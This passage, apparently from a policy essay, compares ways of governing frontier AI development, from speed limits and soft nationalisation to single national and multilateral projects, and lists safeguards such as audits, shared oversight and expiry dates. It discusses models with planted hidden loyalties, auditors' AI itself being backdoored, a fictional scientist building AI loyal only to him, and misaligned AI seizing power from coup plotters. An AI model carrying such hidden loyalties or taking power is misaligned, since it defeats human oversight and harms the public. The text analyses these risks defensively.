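| Targeted measures | Company leaders, within the rules | Employees and boards; the government, if it can block a release | Auditors, for the risks the law lists | Company insiders first, customers later |
| Speed limit | Company leaders, up to a limit set by law or a regulator | The regulator; companies, through the courts | Auditors with wide access to records of compute and research | Company insiders, with a less valuable head start |
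| Soft nationalisation | Company leaders and the executive, through bargaining or pressure | Companies, at the risk of losing business; courts | Officials, often in secret | Company insiders and favoured agencies |
| Single state-led project | Project leaders and the president | Staff; a safety board or Congress, if the law gives them a veto | People with security clearances | Project leaders and the officials they choose |

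#### Targeted measures

Under targeted measures, power stays with a few companies and the people who run them. Rival companies are one check on those people, since they can expose a competitor's faults and sell a similar model. Employees are another check as long as the company still needs them.

Boards are a less reliable check. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid in his communications", and he was back within days. Amodei wants AI companies to separate powers more than ordinary companies do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Such a body helps only if its members can learn what the company's leaders are doing with unreleased models and can replace those leaders in time.

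Founders' good intentions are not enough either. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, observe that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what other companies would do with AI, and that the market then changed their own companies too. Karpf doubts Amodei's plan to slow down because he holds a similar view of business.

Anthropic's proposed tests cover four areas, but none of them is whom a model serves. A model that did exactly what the chief executive secretly wanted would not be out of control, so it might pass. Congress could close this gap by adding a test for hidden loyalties, since assessors would already have access to the model.

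#### Speed limits

A speed limit makes exclusive access less valuable. If research runs at the old pace instead of four times faster, a three-month head start puts insiders ahead by three months of progress at the old pace instead of a year. A slower pace also gives courts and legislatures more time to prepare before AI could help with a coup.

The regulator gains discretion in return, and officials could use it to hold one developer back while a favoured rival pulls ahead. That would create the kind of lead the limit is meant to prevent. Still, a regulator with a veto and no models of its own can obstruct a company but can't use AI against the public.

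This protection would disappear if the law exempted the government's own work. If private developers had to slow down while a military programme continued at full speed, the executive might within a few years have much better models than anyone who could oversee it. A speed limit meant to prevent the concentration of power therefore has to apply to public projects as well.

#### Soft nationalisation

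Soft nationalisation gives the executive influence that Congress may never have voted on. Officials can pressure companies with contracts, export approvals or the threat of a blacklist. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can refuse, but that refusing may seriously harm it.

A government can also gain leverage over a company by owning shares in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that the Trump administration took stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies within a year. A golden share gives its holder special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, however small the holding. The administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

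Companies may welcome a government stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had privately pitched one to administration officials for months. A stake would give the developer a powerful ally and officials influence over a frontier model. Trump's camp is divided on such stakes. In June, David Sacks warned against them while Trump hinted that he liked them, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

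Contracts can also protect the public. Forethought considers them one of the more promising safeguards because a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. The company could forbid illegal uses, and the government could insist on audits for hidden loyalties. But this works only if each side can refuse the other's terms without risking ruin. A supplier that expects the government to blacklist it for refusing will probably agree to weaker terms.

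### Hadshar and Davidson's case against a single project

A single state-led project would remove the rival developers that act as a check under the other three approaches. In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways this would concentrate power.

Fewer people outside the project would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. A monopoly would also be under less pressure than competing companies to convince customers that its models serve them and not the developer.

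Second, the rest of society would have worse AI. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. A single project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to rivals, so everyone else would be less able to compete with, investigate or resist it.

Third, the project and the government would become less independent of each other. A president doesn't have time to work closely with every company in an industry, but could work very closely with one project. The project would also gain the state's resources.

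According to Forethought's work on coups, a project that is far ahead would be hard to audit, because only its own staff and AI would have the expertise to check its models, and the AI doing the checking could itself have a hidden loyalty. Several developers with similar capabilities could use their models to monitor one another's. If a government relies on a single supplier, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could also affect all its systems at once.

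The president who creates such a project may not end up controlling it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government gives a scientist very broad authority to run a national project. He replaces the human researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it build secret loyalty to him into later systems. When the president moves towards war, the scientist has military robots surround the White House. The scenario is fictional, but it gives politicians a selfish reason to want checks on a project they might otherwise expect to control.

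#### Power may concentrate anyway

Keeping several companies in the field now doesn't guarantee that several will remain. Training costs are rising, and the first company to automate its research might leave the others far behind. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that tackle global problems, has discussed a scenario in which the executives of one such company come to dominate the United States and then the world. A public monopoly looks less bad if that is the likely alternative.

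Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would add less concentration if one developer were going to pull far ahead anyway, but they think governments could prevent that. Officials could supervise how the leading developer trains and uses AI, and require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips.

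The last rule would cap the leader's advantage. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, and Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods add a factor of three. Together they would increase effective compute twelvefold a year, so a model with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be about 11 months behind. If AI sped up research, the same gap would represent less time. But the rule would weaken security, because every buyer would have weights that foreign spies want.

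#### A public project can have checks that a company lacks

Congress could give a national project a board, an inspector and a charter, and voters could replace the politicians responsible for it. Shareholders' rights, by contrast, were never meant to control political power. Hadshar and Davidson agree that good design would help. They suggest having companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbidding the project to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in the media.

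Hadshar and Davidson reply that a project's leaders could abandon these policies later. A project without rivals would lose little if it stopped selling its best models, whereas a company would lose customers to its competitors. They have seen no convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to a private company that is far ahead. In both cases, outsiders need to control something the leader can't do without, such as chips or electricity.

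#### Loss of control may matter more

The question of who controls AI matters only if people can keep it under control. With more developers, there are more chances that one of them will build a system nobody can stop. If three developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%, so a single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer.

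How this compares with the danger of dictatorship depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose a merger raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If it also cut the chance of losing control from 14% to 10%, and both outcomes were equally bad, the merger would be worthwhile. If China responded by racing harder, so that the chance of losing control fell only to 12%, the merger would not be worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion therefore rests partly on their fairly low estimate of the danger from misaligned AI, and they list this as one way they could be wrong.

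The two dangers also overlap. Plotters who relied on AI would have to give it control of weapons and remove the people who could stop it. Forethought points out that if the AI had hidden aims of its own, their coup might succeed only for the AI to then take power from them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that some conditions would help both people and misaligned AI to seize power. Audits that look for hidden aims would protect against both dangers.

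### Political positions on who should hold power

Thierer rejects every form of government ownership, including small stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would choose winners, and that companies would then compete for political favour instead of customers. His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air routes and fares. President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, but Kahn found it so captured by the airlines that he thought it best to abolish it.

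Thierer also worries about free speech, because a government with a stake in AI companies could influence their models' answers. He compares this with threats by the head of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. These cases are good evidence that officials misuse leverage, but weaker evidence about whether competition would survive if one company automated its research first. Thierer opposes licensing as well as government ownership, but accepts broad taxes and general regulation.

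Ackerman draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear of concentrated power. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. An earlier essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, concedes that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. He would like Congress to restore a requisition power that lapsed in 1953, and would threaten to add judges to the Supreme Court if the Court blocked this.

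Ackerman is right that voters have almost no say over a handful of executives whose decisions could affect everyone. But his method would strengthen the presidency and weaken the courts, and every later president would inherit the result. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that even taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

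That argument concerns a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). The government would get votes and equal representation on each board, so that it could block harmful decisions. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* shares his worry about tech oligarchs but rejects his solution.

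Who gains power would depend largely on who cast the public's votes. If the president appointed the fund's managers, one person could influence every major developer at once. Independent managers with long, staggered terms would reduce this danger.

The left disagrees about public ownership of AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI should belong to the public because it was built from humanity's collective work. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to cheapen labour, and that public ownership would not change this. A similar objection applies to political power, because an AI workforce that can't refuse orders is just as dangerous under a public owner as under a private one.

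Amodei trusts neither governments nor companies with full control of very powerful AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and require those used abroad to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving a court an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, and he would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

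These are useful limits on the state, though the last would be hard to enforce if the government kept its best model secret. Amodei's proposals would also leave companies like his own in charge of development, so he has a stake in how much power the state gets. He does support mandatory testing and laws that slow development, which would put some limits on companies.

#### A multilateral project of democracies

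Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that progress becomes so fast that the first project to build AGI effectively governs the world. In that case, whoever controls the project would control the army and economy it could build. Forethought thinks the possibility makes several features more desirable:

- Governments lead the project, because democratic government has been tested as a way to control political power and corporate governance has not.
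- Several countries share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- The members are democracies. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept a global democracy, and fears that one might be more open to authoritarian rule.
- The arrangement is temporary, and members have to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years.
- Each country's share of the vote is fixed in advance and roughly reflects its size. Otherwise a country might gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.
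- Countries outside the project receive large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty.

On the third point, Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, 31% thought so.

Forethought presents the note as unfinished work and does not claim that such a project would be best overall. The note seems to conflict with Forethought's advice on coups, which is to avoid centralisation unless other risks require it. The two are consistent if centralisation is a last resort and the note describes its least dangerous form.

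The note also contains the argument that development should stay private because a company is less likely than a state project to become a world government, since the company's own government has far more force and can step in. Forethought replies that a government stepping in late would create a national project in a hurry and without allies.

Shared voting rights may also be weak protection if the data centres are all in one country. If that country's leaders ignored a vote, the other members could do little unless they had copies of the model or controlled supplies of essential chips. A multilateral project that spread its hardware across several countries would be harder for one member to seize, but it would have more sites to defend against theft.

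### Safeguards that could serve any approach

Most of the safeguards Forethought recommends do not depend on who owns the developers. Some have a track record in other fields, and developers or governments have tried a few with AI.

**Several overseers.** In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If one supplier's models had a hidden loyalty, the others might detect it or at least not share it. Forethought warns that this safeguard fails if all the suppliers use the same developer's AI to design their systems. It also recommends dividing command of autonomous weapons among many officers, or requiring several people to approve large operations, so that no one person could direct enough weapons to stage a coup.

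Independent overseers have also investigated developers. METR and Redwood did so after the Hugging Face attack, but only by invitation and within limits that OpenAI set.

**Access for courts and legislatures.** Courts can stop a president from seizing an industry, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War. But courts might be unable to check a secret project, because nobody would have the information needed to sue.

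Forethought therefore recommends briefing legislators from all major parties on what the strongest internal models can do and who uses them. Nobody has tried this as a standing requirement for frontier AI. Congress has general powers to investigate but otherwise depends on what developers and officials choose to disclose.

**Published rules on model behaviour.** OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules for how their public models should behave. Forethought wants such rules to make models obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty or get around a developer's security. It also wants the rules to cover internal and military models, with at least a redacted version made public. Otherwise a company could publish strict rules for its customers' model and give its chief executive a model with no rules.

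To check that a model follows a published rule, independent testers would have to look for situations in which it helps with a coup, and auditors would need the training data and code to search for hidden loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne consider the available defences seriously underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay to improve them. They propose exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security while private specialists try to poison a model. These exercises could also teach the agencies how to plant hidden loyalties, so people outside the executive should see the results.

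Testing rules need a secure record of a model's weights. If developers stored copies of this record in several places right after training, auditors could also use it to tell whether someone had altered the model since, but not whether the model already had a hidden loyalty when training ended.

**Shared access.** Competition has given the public access to strong models, usually after a delay and with restrictions. Sharing is harder when a model could help someone build a weapon. Forethought proposes giving each trusted group access to different abilities. The people who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first, while political strategy tools would go to all parties and, where safe, the public. Several people would monitor the use of any dangerous ability. This carries some risk of leaks, but so does giving one official unrestricted access in secret.

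**Expiry dates.** The power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expired in 1953 because Congress chose not to renew it. The government still lacks that power, which is an obstacle to a forced takeover of AI companies. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent for an interim agreement that members had to renegotiate. Neither case involved an institution strong enough to ignore its deadline.

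An expiry date is also a weak limit if renewal becomes routine. Congress kept renewing the rest of the Defense Production Act, and presidents found new uses for it, from energy supplies to medical equipment. For an AI project, the law could require a new vote before each large increase in compute, when Congress could still refuse to supply the compute.

Leaders could remove many of these safeguards on their way to seizing power. Forethought still expects the safeguards to help, because many people who would seize power if given an easy opportunity would not work for years to create one. Leaders also don't yet know who will end up with the strongest AI, so each has a reason to support limits on whoever does. That reason will weaken once one company or government is clearly ahead.
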